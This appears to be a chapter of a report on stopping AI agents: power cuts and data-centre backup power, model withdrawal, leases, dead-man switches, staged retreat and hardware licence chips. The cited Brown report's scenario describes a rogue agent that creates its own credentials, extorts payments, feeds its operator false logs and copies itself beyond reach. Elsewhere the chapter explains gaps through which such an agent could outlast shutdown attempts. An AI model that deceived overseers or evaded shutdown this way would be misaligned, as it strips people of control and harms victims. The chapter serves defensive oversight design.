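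## Cutting electrical power and withdrawing a model everywhere

When no command gets through to an agent, the obvious last resort is to cut its power. The retailer can't do this, because its agent runs on one of thousands of machines in a building that AWS controls. A utility could disconnect the whole building, but that would affect every other customer there, and the agent would probably keep running for hours because data centres have extensive backup power.

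### From the grid to the chips

Electricity reaches a data centre through a high-voltage line. Transformers lower the voltage, and the electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to the racks of servers. When the grid's voltage drops, the UPS can switch to batteries almost instantly and power the servers until a diesel generator starts up and takes over.

NERC's *Incident Review* describes three designs for backup power in data centres. Some data centres have large battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), each serving many racks, while others put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A third design replaces the batteries with a heavy flywheel, which keeps generating power as it slows down, until a clutch connects a diesel engine.

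None of this equipment can distinguish a deliberate cut from a fault, so it keeps the chips running in both cases. The table shows what a cut at different points would do in a typical building. The times are rough because fuel and battery capacity vary between sites.

| Where somebody cuts the power | What still supplies the chips | How long they keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's line | Batteries, then generators | Hours, or days with fuel deliveries |
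| The utility's line, with the generators disabled | Batteries | Minutes |
| One of a server's two power feeds | The other feed | Indefinitely |
| Both feeds to a rack | Batteries in the rack, if it has them | Minutes at most |
| The emergency power-off button | Nothing in that room or zone | They stop at once |

Cutting power stops the chips only if the grid supply and the generators are both off. An electrical fault caused this at Cloudflare's data centre in 2023, and a fire department in the Gulf did it deliberately in March 2026. In a planned shutdown, staff could disable the generators and then disconnect the grid, leaving the servers a few minutes of battery power to save their logs (about five, if the batteries matched those at Google's London site). A utility can't do this without the cooperation of the people who run the building.

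### Virginia's data centres leave the grid

Several unplanned events in Northern Virginia have shown what happens when many data centres lose grid power at once. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried three times at each end to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. As a result, the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

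About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid. NERC found that utility equipment had not disconnected any of the data centres. Many data centres count voltage dips and switch to backup power, typically after three within a minute. They then stay on backup power until a person reconnects them. About 1,260 MW of the demand dropped off at the third dip and didn't return for hours. The lost demand was spread over 60 connection points and 25 substations (Lauby, 2025, *NERC Activities and Plans to Address Reliability Impacts from Large Load Integration*).

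It happened again on 17 February 2025. Lauby puts that loss at 1,800 MW, while PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic, puts it at about 1,500 MW.

The largest such event in PJM's history was on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 am, part of a power line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because loose or badly tightened bolts had caused the joint to overheat. Preliminary findings in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) show that 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid within half a minute and another 1,099 MW left about a minute later. PJM gives the total as about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those figures. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

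It is unclear how much of this demand came from AI. But these events show that if a utility disconnected a data centre to stop an AI, the building's generators would start. For hours on that evening in July 2024, many of these buildings were already off grid power, so a utility could not have shut them down by disconnecting them.

The simultaneous switch is also an unusual common-cause failure, because every device worked as its owner intended. Shalin Savalia, an AWS electrical engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data-centre companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their equipment responds to the same dip in the same way. He wants owners to coordinate their settings with utilities.

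### Stopping many data centres at once

Those disconnections also disturbed the grid, which has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When a large amount of demand vanishes, power stations are suddenly producing too much, which raises the grid's frequency. The voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Power stations then have to reduce output quickly, which is hard for any already running at their minimum.

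In July 2026, demand in the Virginia zone fell by about 22% in roughly a minute. The frequency across the eastern grid rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. Nobody lost power as a result. But when the first group of data centres disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect. A larger first group could set off a longer chain of disconnections.

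Smaller grids are less able to absorb such losses. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) lists four sudden drops in data-centre demand in Ireland. The drops grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

A government that ordered many data centres to shut down at once could cause the same problem. If utilities disconnected them, the grid would lose all that demand at once while the AI kept running on backup power. Shutting them down gradually would be safer. A loss of 3,800 MW spread evenly over half an hour is about 127 MW a minute, and power stations could reduce their output at the same rate. However, an AI could keep running for up to 30 more minutes in the last data centres to shut down. Bringing the data centres back would need similar care, because NERC warns that a sudden return of demand is also hard to manage.

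Officials could avoid most of this difficulty if they knew where the AI was running. A server with eight AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts, too little for a grid operator to notice its loss. The danger comes when officials don't know which machines to stop, or when the model they want to stop occupies a large share of a company's chips. Even stopping the model in software lowers demand, because idle chips use less power, though the company can often give them other work.

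New rules for data centres address this danger to the grid. Federal regulators have told NERC to file the first reliability standards for data centres by 31 December 2026, and PJM expects that requirements to stay connected during brief faults will follow in 2027. A data centre that meets those requirements will switch to backup power less often, but it will still switch if somebody cuts the line.

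### Sites that make their own power

Some new data centres will hardly depend on a utility. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports plans for 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, to generate power on site with gas turbines, fuel cells and other equipment. On-site generation is the main source of power at 12 projects, which total about 10.6 gigawatts. Most of these sites don't exist yet, and critics doubt that many of the largest will be built.

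At an off-grid site, officials could try to cut the gas instead of the electricity, but the site might keep running on diesel generators. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia did this for 24 hours when a breakdown stopped its turbines.

Failures of on-site power can also stop an AI when nobody wants it to stop. A campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate project, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment. An owner can shut down an off-grid site more easily, because the same company may control the turbines, generators and computers.

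### The emergency power-off button

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, usually a large red one near the door, that cuts all power, including power from the batteries. It is meant to protect firefighters from live equipment.

In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code sets the main rules for cutting power to computer rooms. It lets designers use less restrictive wiring methods, for example under a raised floor, if the room meets certain conditions. One condition is a way to disconnect all the computers in the room, or in a marked zone of it, along with the air conditioning that serves them. Authorised staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls in a fire. If the UPS is in the room, the disconnection generally has to separate the UPS batteries from the equipment as well.

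A designer who follows the code's ordinary wiring rules instead doesn't need the button. The article also lets systems that have to run continuously, for reasons such as public safety or business continuity, omit the remote control if, among other things, the site has an approved procedure for removing power and a qualified person is always available to guide firefighters.

Many data center operators prefer not to install an emergency power-off button because an accidental press or a wiring fault can shut down a whole room, despite its backup batteries and generators. A visitor may mistake the button for the door release, or a contractor may knock it with a ladder. Other operators install the button but keep it under a cover or require two separate actions to trigger it. These choices are reasonable because most customers are far more likely to be affected by an accidental press than by an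 AI that needs stopping.

Some buildings may not have an emergency power-off button, which is the fastest physical stop. Without one, staff would have to open the breakers by hand, which takes longer. In a large building, even a button may not cut all the power, because it typically covers one room or zone. A 100 MW building with battery units of 2 to 5 MW would have 20 to 50 of them, and one button would reach only a few.

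A company that runs AI in its own building could plan for this by putting the agent's servers in one zone and its monitor and log store in another. The record of what happened would then survive if someone pressed the button for the agent's zone, except for log entries that hadn't yet left that zone.

### Who could order a power cut

A willing operator can shut down its own building, so a power cut from outside matters mainly when the people in charge won't or can't act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report on this case in the United States, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut an AI's power quickly. They call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

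They place it last in a ladder of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise. The table's first three columns summarise their ladder, and the last is inferred from the outages described in earlier sections.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail against a rogue AI | How an outage could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | The monitor or its alerts are down |
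| 2. Disconnect the AI voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about | The identity provider is down |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | The control plane is down |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Phones and door locks are down |
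| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | The companies are hard to reach |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | The building may already be on backup power |

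Cutting power becomes relevant only when the earlier responses fail. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's own systems against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. They add that these are not independent, since a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people responsible.

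The report's argument concerns a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that somebody can identify. It doesn't depend on an extreme emergency, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In the report's example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, and sends the firm false logs.

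The report finds five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move before an order is carried out.

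In their own example, the data centre's operator looks like a better target for a court order than the utility, because the operator can disconnect the firm's racks, batteries included, without stopping its other tenants. The utility can only disconnect the whole building, and the generators would then start. An order to the operator still takes time, so there is a strong case for preparing one in advance.

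The report leaves out ordinary failures because somebody can order their owners to act. An outage weakens this distinction. The retailer would willingly stop its agent, but ordering it to do so is useless if the retailer has no working way to send the command.

Officials already have one quick way to take data centres off the grid, though it is meant to keep the computers running. Hoplamazian reports in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that during heat waves in 2026, the US Energy Department let two grid operators tell large customers to switch to their own generators. PJM warned customers in early July to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but didn't have to order it. The procedure shows that a grid operator can organise a disconnection at short notice, but data centres accept it because their computers stay on.

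Finding the right building may get a little easier. PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users, and NERC is drafting its own criteria for registering data centres. Wharton reports a threshold of 50 MW in the NERC draft, while Power Magazine reports 20 MW. Even a site just below 20 MW could hold more than a thousand servers with eight AI chips each, and a copy of a large model may need only a few of those servers. A registry of buildings also wouldn't show which models run in them.

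### One model at many sites

A popular model runs in many buildings at once. Its developer may serve it from several regions and through other companies' clouds. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." If someone cut power to one building, the system would send that building's requests to the others, as its developer designed it to do in an outage.

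Withdrawing the model in software is more practical, and the developer can do it in stages. The quickest step is to refuse new requests at the service that passes customers' requests to the model, which leaves the model's servers running but idle. The developer can then shut down the copies on those servers, and finally delete the stored weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each further step makes the model less likely to come back online by accident and slower to restore deliberately.

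When a model runs at many sites, even a reliable stop command can fail at one of them. Suppose a developer sends the command to 20 sites, and each has a 99% chance of carrying it out. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 stop is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the model would still be running somewhere after nearly one attempt in five.

Resending the command to any site that missed it would raise the chance to 99.8%, if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Resending helps when a message was lost, but not when the site has lost its connection, because the second command will fail for the same reason. The developer also has to know which sites missed the command, so every site should confirm that it has stopped, and the developer should treat silence as a failure. A site cut off from outside may be harmless for the moment, but it could still be serving agents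 in the same building, and it will still have the model when its connection returns.

Such commands can't reach every copy of a model. A developer can't withdraw weights it has published, and if it has licensed them for private use, as in the Brown example, it depends on the customer to withdraw them. Off switches built into chips might one day cover these copies. If the model runs on another company's cloud, such as Amazon's or Google's, the developer can ask that company to withdraw it, but the stop then also depends on the company's staff and systems.

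### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from all users at short notice. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies had access to it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

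Perez recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable down. The withdrawal itself may have taken more or less time.

The government was concerned about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm, but it complied. It then trained a classifier that blocked the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

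The episode is better evidence than a drill because the stop was real, unexpected and expensive for the company. It shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model from the public without cutting power or locating particular agents. But conditions were nearly ideal. The order named the models, Anthropic's networks and sign-in systems were presumably working, the company obeyed despite disagreeing, and nothing suggests that the models resisted.

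An order about foreign nationals also cut off American users, because Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals. A developer that can stop a model only for everyone will probably hesitate longer in an emergency, particularly if its customers include hospitals. During an outage, it would also know less about whom the stop would hurt.

If the order had instead arrived during a failure like AWS's in October 2025, and the models were running on the affected machines, shutting those machines down could have taken hours, because machines that had lost their leases couldn't change state. Engineers should have been able to refuse requests at the entrance much sooner, if they could sign in and the entrance read its settings from somewhere unaffected. If the entrance itself had failed, customers couldn't have reached the model anyway. But agents that the developer's own staff run may reach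 the model by an internal route, and those that do would have kept running.

Customers' agents also don't necessarily stop when a model is withdrawn, because many programs switch to a backup model when the first one is unavailable. If the retailer's agent did so, it could continue deleting accounts a few seconds later, using a different model with the same instructions and credentials. That may be fine if the fault lay in the withdrawn model. But if a badly written instruction was causing the agent to delete the wrong accounts, the withdrawal would change very little, and the retailer would still have to close the gateway in front of its database.

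Perez points out that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how to restart it, whereas Anthropic's models returned in steps that depended on evidence. A restart after an outage calls for similar care, but Anthropic had more than two weeks to prepare, and customers will want their service back within minutes of an outage.

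## Automatic stopping when contact with overseers is lost

Stop commands, revoked permissions and withdrawn models all depend on a message getting through. Developers can instead build the agent to stop when messages no longer arrive.

Suppose the link between the retailer's agent and its operator fails at noon, and by 12:05 the agent has received no stop order. The operator may not have sent one, or may have sent one at 12:01 that the network lost. The agent can't distinguish these cases, and smarter software wouldn't change that, so the designer has to choose a default in advance. If the agent continues, a lost order has no effect until the link returns, but if it stops, every network fault interrupts work that may have been harmless.

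### The split-network proof

A well-known result in computer science shows why no protocol can avoid this choice. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, Gilbert and Lynch consider two guarantees for a value that people can read and change from different machines. Consistency means any read that begins after a change has finished returns the new value or a later one. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer.

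To show that no algorithm can guarantee both when the network may lose messages, they split the machines into two groups and assume that every message between the groups is lost. Somebody changes the value in one group, and because the system is available, the change finishes. Somebody then reads the value in the other group and, for the same reason, gets an answer. No message from the first group has arrived, so the second group's machines are in the same state as if nobody had changed the value. They return the old value, which breaks consistency.

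In the retailer's case, the value is "run" or "stop". The operator changes it on one side of the split and the agent reads it on the other. If the agent must always get an answer, it will get "run" even after the operator has changed the value to "stop".

Gilbert and Lynch then give every machine a timer and assume that a message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. Guaranteeing both properties is still impossible, but the agent can detect that it is cut off. If a message takes at most two seconds each way and the central machine needs one second to process it, more than five seconds without a reply means that something was lost. The agent then has good evidence that its information may be out of date, but it can't determine whether there is a stop order.

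One proposal is to accept old values during a network split and limit how long they can persist after the network recovers. That is reasonable for a web page, but with a stop setting it means the order takes effect only after the outage, when the operator could have stopped the agent anyway.

### Leases

A lease makes a different compromise by letting the agent run on old information, but only for a fixed time. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method for office workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. The server might grant a workstation a ten-second lease on a file, during which the workstation could use its copy without asking again. Before changing the file, the server asked every leaseholder for approval. If it couldn't reach one, it waited for that lease to expire and then made the change. A broken connection could therefore delay a change by no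 more than the length of the lease.

For an AI agent, the steps would be:

1. **Grant:** A lease server checks that nobody has ordered a stop, then sends the agent a signed permission to run for, say, five minutes.
2. **Renew:** The agent's program asks for a new lease well before the old one ends.
3. **Refuse:** To stop the agent, the operator tells the lease server to grant no more renewals. The operator can also send an ordinary stop command, which is faster if it arrives.
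4. **Expire:** An agent without a new lease stops when the old one ends.

After five minutes plus a small margin, the operator can treat the agent as stopped, even without confirmation from the agent's side. The access tokens described earlier are also leases of this kind, but they apply to an agent's permissions, while AWS's leases apply to its hosts.

A heartbeat lets someone notice that contact has been lost, while a lease also stops the agent when that happens. But if the server renews leases whenever the server itself is working, an agent could hold a valid lease while its monitor is down. Similarly, FirstEnergy's server passed its start-up checks in 2003 while its alarm software was still frozen. The retailer's lease server should therefore renew a lease only if a recent test event has passed through the monitor and the log store has confirmed recent records.

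Leases also depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long the holder can safely use a lease:

usable time = lease length − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If the server grants a 300-second lease, delivery takes one second and the clocks may disagree by four, the agent should assume it has 295 seconds. A slow clock on the agent's machine or a fast one on the server is dangerous because the agent may keep running after the server has counted it as stopped. The opposite errors only cause early stops or extra renewals. The server can send the lease as a duration, so the clocks don't have to show the same time of day, and only the limit on their drift has to be known. On a clock that runs 1% slow, a five-minute lease lasts about 303 seconds.

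A frozen program is a bigger problem. If the cloud provider pauses the machine for ten minutes just after the agent's program checks its lease, the program can resume and make its planned deletion after the lease has expired. A slow program applied an outdated plan in much the same way at AWS in October 2025. It is safer for the gateway in front of the database to check the lease as each deletion arrives. The gateway can do this with its own clock and a key for verifying signatures, without contacting the lease server.

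The lease server also has to restart safely after a crash. Gray and Cheriton's file server can do this by waiting for the longest lease it has granted to expire before it accepts any changes. A lease server for agents must also preserve its stop orders, because without them an agent that had stopped correctly could reconnect and receive a new lease.

### How long a lease should last

Suppose the agent loses contact 49 times a year: 40 times for 30 seconds, eight times for 10 minutes and once for four hours. If its program renews the lease almost continuously, the agent stops whenever a loss of contact lasts longer than the lease. All the stops in the table are needless because nobody ordered them.

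| Lease | Needless stops a year | Longest run without contact | Total run without contact | Total time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 49 | 15 seconds | 12 minutes | 5 hours 28 minutes |
| 1 minute | 9 | 1 minute | 29 minutes | 5 hours 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 9 | 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 1 | 11 minutes | 1 hour 51 minutes | 3 hours 49 minutes |
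| 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| 5 hours | 0 | 4 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes | None |

A one-hour lease causes eight fewer stops a year than a five-minute lease, but it allows 95 more minutes without contact. That tradeoff is good for an agent that takes half a day to restart, but poor for one that deletes customers' accounts.

On these figures, the best lease lengths are just above a common outage length. A one-minute lease causes no more stops than a five-minute one, since both outlast the 30-second losses and neither outlasts the 10-minute ones. An 11-minute lease causes one stop, as does a one-hour lease. Real outages vary more in length, but a company with a year of network records could look for similar gaps between common outage lengths before choosing a lease length.

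Frequent renewals add little load. In Gray and Cheriton's calculations for their file system, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic by 90% compared with checking every time, and total server load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. An AI agent on a one-minute lease would add even less. The main drawback of short leases is that they make the agent stop during brief outages.

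Operators will be tempted to avoid those stops by lengthening the lease, as Microsoft did with its tokens, and nobody will complain that the lease is too long until someone needs it to expire.

### Stops that need no message

Railways have had an automatic stop of this kind since the nineteenth century. In 1893, as Perez notes, Congress required US railways to fit continuous brakes, which the driver works from the locomotive. In the usual automatic air brake, a pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each carriage has its own tank of air. The brakes stay off as long as the locomotive keeps up the pressure in the pipe. If the train breaks in two, the pressure drops and each carriage applies its brakes with air from its tank.

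But the stored air eventually runs out. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters shut down the locomotive of a parked oil train after a small fire. The air holding the locomotive brakes slowly leaked away, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A default that is safe at first may become unsafe hours later, so an agent also needs to stay stopped without power or human attention.

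In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core. If the current fails, gravity drops the rods into the core and the chain reaction stops within seconds. This is about as close as engineering gets to a stop that can't fail for lack of power. But the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, about 6% of full power at first and around 1% some hours later, so the reactor still needs cooling.

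A drone that loses contact with its operator can't simply shut down, because it would fall. Operators instead program a lost-link procedure, which starts after the control signal has been missing for a set time. Depending on the drone and the place, it may hover, land where it is, or climb to a set height and fly back to its launch point. Flying back usually requires satellite navigation, so interference that blocks both the control signal and the satellite signal could leave the drone unable to return. An AI agent's stopping procedure can also depend on something the outage has disabled, for example if the agent has to save its work in the cloud region that has just failed.

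### Cancelling orders on trading venues

Financial exchanges have the closest working counterpart to an AI lease. A trading program's orders can still be filled after the program loses its connection to the exchange. If prices move in the meantime, the trader may buy at an outdated price.

CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how a large US derivatives exchange handles a lost connection to a trader's system. If the exchange receives no message from the system for longer than an agreed heartbeat interval, it sends a test request. If it gets no reply by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the trader's waiting orders, except those placed to last until a set date or until cancelled. The service is on by default for new connections. Orders are kept if the trader logs out properly or a backup connection takes over.

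Two silent intervals also trigger the cancellation at the exchange operator Cboe, where the shortest interval is five seconds, so cancellation can happen after ten seconds. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* tells traders to choose the interval based on the speed and reliability of their connection, which is the same tradeoff as in the table above. *Dead man's switch*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, describes a mechanism that is almost exactly a lease. The customer's program sends a request that starts a countdown, and each new request restarts it. Kraken recommends a countdown of 60 seconds and a request every 15 to 20 seconds, so one lost request does not let the countdown run out.

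In all three systems, the exchange cancels the orders, so cancellation works even if the trader's computer has crashed or its program is stuck. This is a strong argument for enforcing an AI agent's lease in the gateway or the database, not just in the agent's own program.

CME Group warns that automatic cancellation fails during periods when the market allows no cancellations, and the trader then has to wait, telephone or reconnect. Cancellation can't undo an order that has already been filled. It can also do harm, since a waiting order may be there to limit the loss on an earlier trade, and cancelling it leaves the trader exposed to a larger loss.

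EU rules for algorithmic trading also require a stop on command, called a kill function. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the version of these rules that Britain kept, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, states in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the kill function doesn't have to be one piece of software, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures, because a sudden mass withdrawal can disturb the market.

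That stop needs a connection, so a companion rule covers traders who lose theirs. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the venue must be able to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to, so a disconnected trader can phone in the request. Neither provision requires automatic cancellation when a connection fails, so traders rely on services like CME's for that.

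An AI equivalent would let the retailer phone its database host and have the host block the agent. The host would need to recognise the retailer's staff without the usual sign-in system and to tell which requests came from the agent.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Stopping, or closing something, can be the wrong default. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck Fukushima Daiichi, control rods entered Unit 1's core as designed and stopped the chain reaction. To remove the remaining heat, the unit had isolation condensers, in which steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of cool water, condensed and flowed back down into the reactor. This needed no pumps and hardly any power, as long as the valves were open.

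As a separate safeguard, a detection circuit closed the valves when it sensed a break in a condenser pipe, which would leak radioactive steam. Its designers had made it fail safe, so if it lost power, it acted as if a pipe had broken. When the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, the circuit lost power and signalled the valves to close, although the pipes were intact. Like the cut-off agent, the circuit had no way to distinguish a real alarm from a dead wire.

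Operators had also closed one valve by hand shortly before the wave arrived, because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed. They then lost the instruments and lights in the control room and couldn't tell whether the condensers were working. Managers elsewhere assumed for hours that they were working, and fuel damage began that evening.

Closing the valves was the right response to a broken pipe, but it was badly wrong for a reactor with no other cooling. The designers had considered only one emergency at a time when they chose which state was safe. An AI agent that runs a building's ventilation could have the same fault if it closes every vent when it loses contact with its overseers. That might be sensible during a fire, but it would be dangerous if a laboratory in the building had to clear fumes.

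### Fail-operational design and staged retreat

An airliner's flight controls are fail-operational partly because several computers can run them. If sensors or computers fail, many Airbus aircraft also switch to simpler control rules with fewer automatic protections. Under the simplest rules, the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. The aircraft loses functions in stages, but the pilot keeps the control needed to land.

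A system that keeps running after it loses contact with its overseers is much harder to build than one that stops. It needs backup parts that won't fail for the same reasons as the main ones, and somebody has to test each mode in which it runs with reduced functions. An AI agent that continues without overseers also needs a limit on what it may do, because nobody is checking its judgement.

A staged retreat suits many agents better than either extreme. The retailer could withdraw the agent's powers one at a time, beginning with those that do the most damage:

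| Time since the last renewal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | Everything |
| 1 to 11 minutes | Finish the merge it has begun, then only search for duplicates |
| 11 minutes to 1 hour | Save its results and log, and call the model no more |
| After 1 hour | Nothing, because the machine shuts itself down |

With the same losses of contact as in the earlier example, deletions would pause nine times a year, but the search would stop only once. The agent could begin at most 60 deletions without contact, compared with 3,600 if everything ran on a one-hour lease.

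These stages have to work offline, so they need a clock on the machine and a fixed list of actions. They also need a rule for resuming work when contact returns. If contact returns after 20 minutes, the agent could resume searching at once, but it should wait to delete anything until somebody has reviewed what happened, particularly if the lease server had a stop order waiting.

The right default depends on how quickly the harm from stopping grows compared with the harm from continuing. Pausing the retailer's clean-up does almost no harm for days, while an undetected mistake does more damage every second. But pausing an AI that sorts patients in an emergency department hurts people within minutes. That AI could continue with a simpler, well-tested set of rules while staff check its decisions in person, and then hand over to them completely. An AI that adjusts a greenhouse could hold its last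 setting overnight, though not for a week in summer.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on where the agent stops. A driverless car that stops in a car park is harmless, but Waymo's stalled cars blocked emergency crews in December 2025. A company therefore has to examine where its agent will stop and who else may need the space.

### Agents and sub-agents that expire

Some proposals for AI agents already include expiry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a shutdown signal for sub-agents and a time limit for orphaned ones. It also suggests limits on how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call other services and how much computing they can use, which restrict what an orphaned agent can do before its time runs out. The report adds that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt a task already under way, since a check at the start may be out of date an hour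 later.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes expiry part of each permission. A permission lists a resource, an operation, the conditions on it and a time to live, after which it disappears. An agent can pass its permissions to a sub-agent, but only with the same time to live or a shorter one:

τ(sub-agent) ≤ τ(parent)

The comparison has to use the time remaining. Suppose the retailer's agent receives a one-hour permission at noon and starts a sub-agent at 12:50. If the sub-agent got a fresh hour, it could run until 1:50 and, just before then, start another that could run until almost 2:50, and the chain could continue indefinitely. If the sub-agent gets only the remaining ten minutes, everything the agent started loses its permissions by 1:00.

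The same rule matters for renewable leases. Suppose there are three levels of agents, each agent renews its sub-agents' leases, and every lease lasts five minutes. If a parent can grant a full five minutes just before its own lease expires, the lowest level may run for up to 15 minutes after the top level loses contact. If no lease can outlast the parent's, all three levels stop within five minutes.

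Unlike a lease, a fixed lifetime ends the agent even if it never loses contact with its overseers. This helps stop agents that people have forgotten about, but a nine-hour job can't finish within an eight-hour lifetime unless somebody can extend it, and routine, automatic extensions turn the lifetime into a lease.

### Chips that need renewed permission

Other proposals build the lease into the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, starts from the problem of reaching stolen or hidden chips. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip with no internet connection, so his proposed chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission.

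The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data. A block holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To increase it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function. Since each licence matches one random number, nobody can reuse an old one. To bypass the licensing, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

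This lease counts work instead of time, which removes the problem of slow clocks. But a chip running at half speed takes twice as long to use up its lease, so nobody can know exactly when a chip that has lost contact will stop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which an expired licence can leave the chip running at reduced capacity, which would be a staged retreat in hardware.

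Nobody can yet buy a chip that stops automatically when it loses contact with its overseers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical, whereas cloud providers already routinely suspend customers' accounts. Even the Chip Security Act, a US bill to verify the location of advanced chips, rules out kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

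### When the licence server fails

The main objection to all these schemes is that the server granting the leases becomes a new common cause of failure. If a thousand agents renew with one server and it is down for longer than a lease, they all stop. The method has had this weakness from the start. emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the 1989 paper, points out that the paper's single file server was also a single point of failure.

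NVIDIA makes the same complaint about chips, arguing that kill switches "create single points of failure". It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption scheme with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without such restrictions, but the objection is still a good one, because the thousands of blocks in Petrie's design, which protect against tampering, all depend on the same authoriser.

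He considers three failures outside the chip. If somebody destroys every signing key, the chips stop permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places. If somebody steals the keys, the thief can issue unlimited licences and the off switch no longer works. He would give different batches of chips different keys and require several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. In case the network fails, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or a courier carrying a storage device as backup. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says chips could also renew their licences "through human-mediated workflows".

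If a licence lasts three days, an agent that deletes one account a second can delete up to 259,200 accounts after the authoriser withdraws permission. A three-day delay is tolerable for stolen chips or a forbidden training run, which take weeks to do their damage, but it makes the licence useless against a runaway agent. An expired chip licence would also stop everything else running on the chip, so the retailer would still want a short lease in its database gateway.

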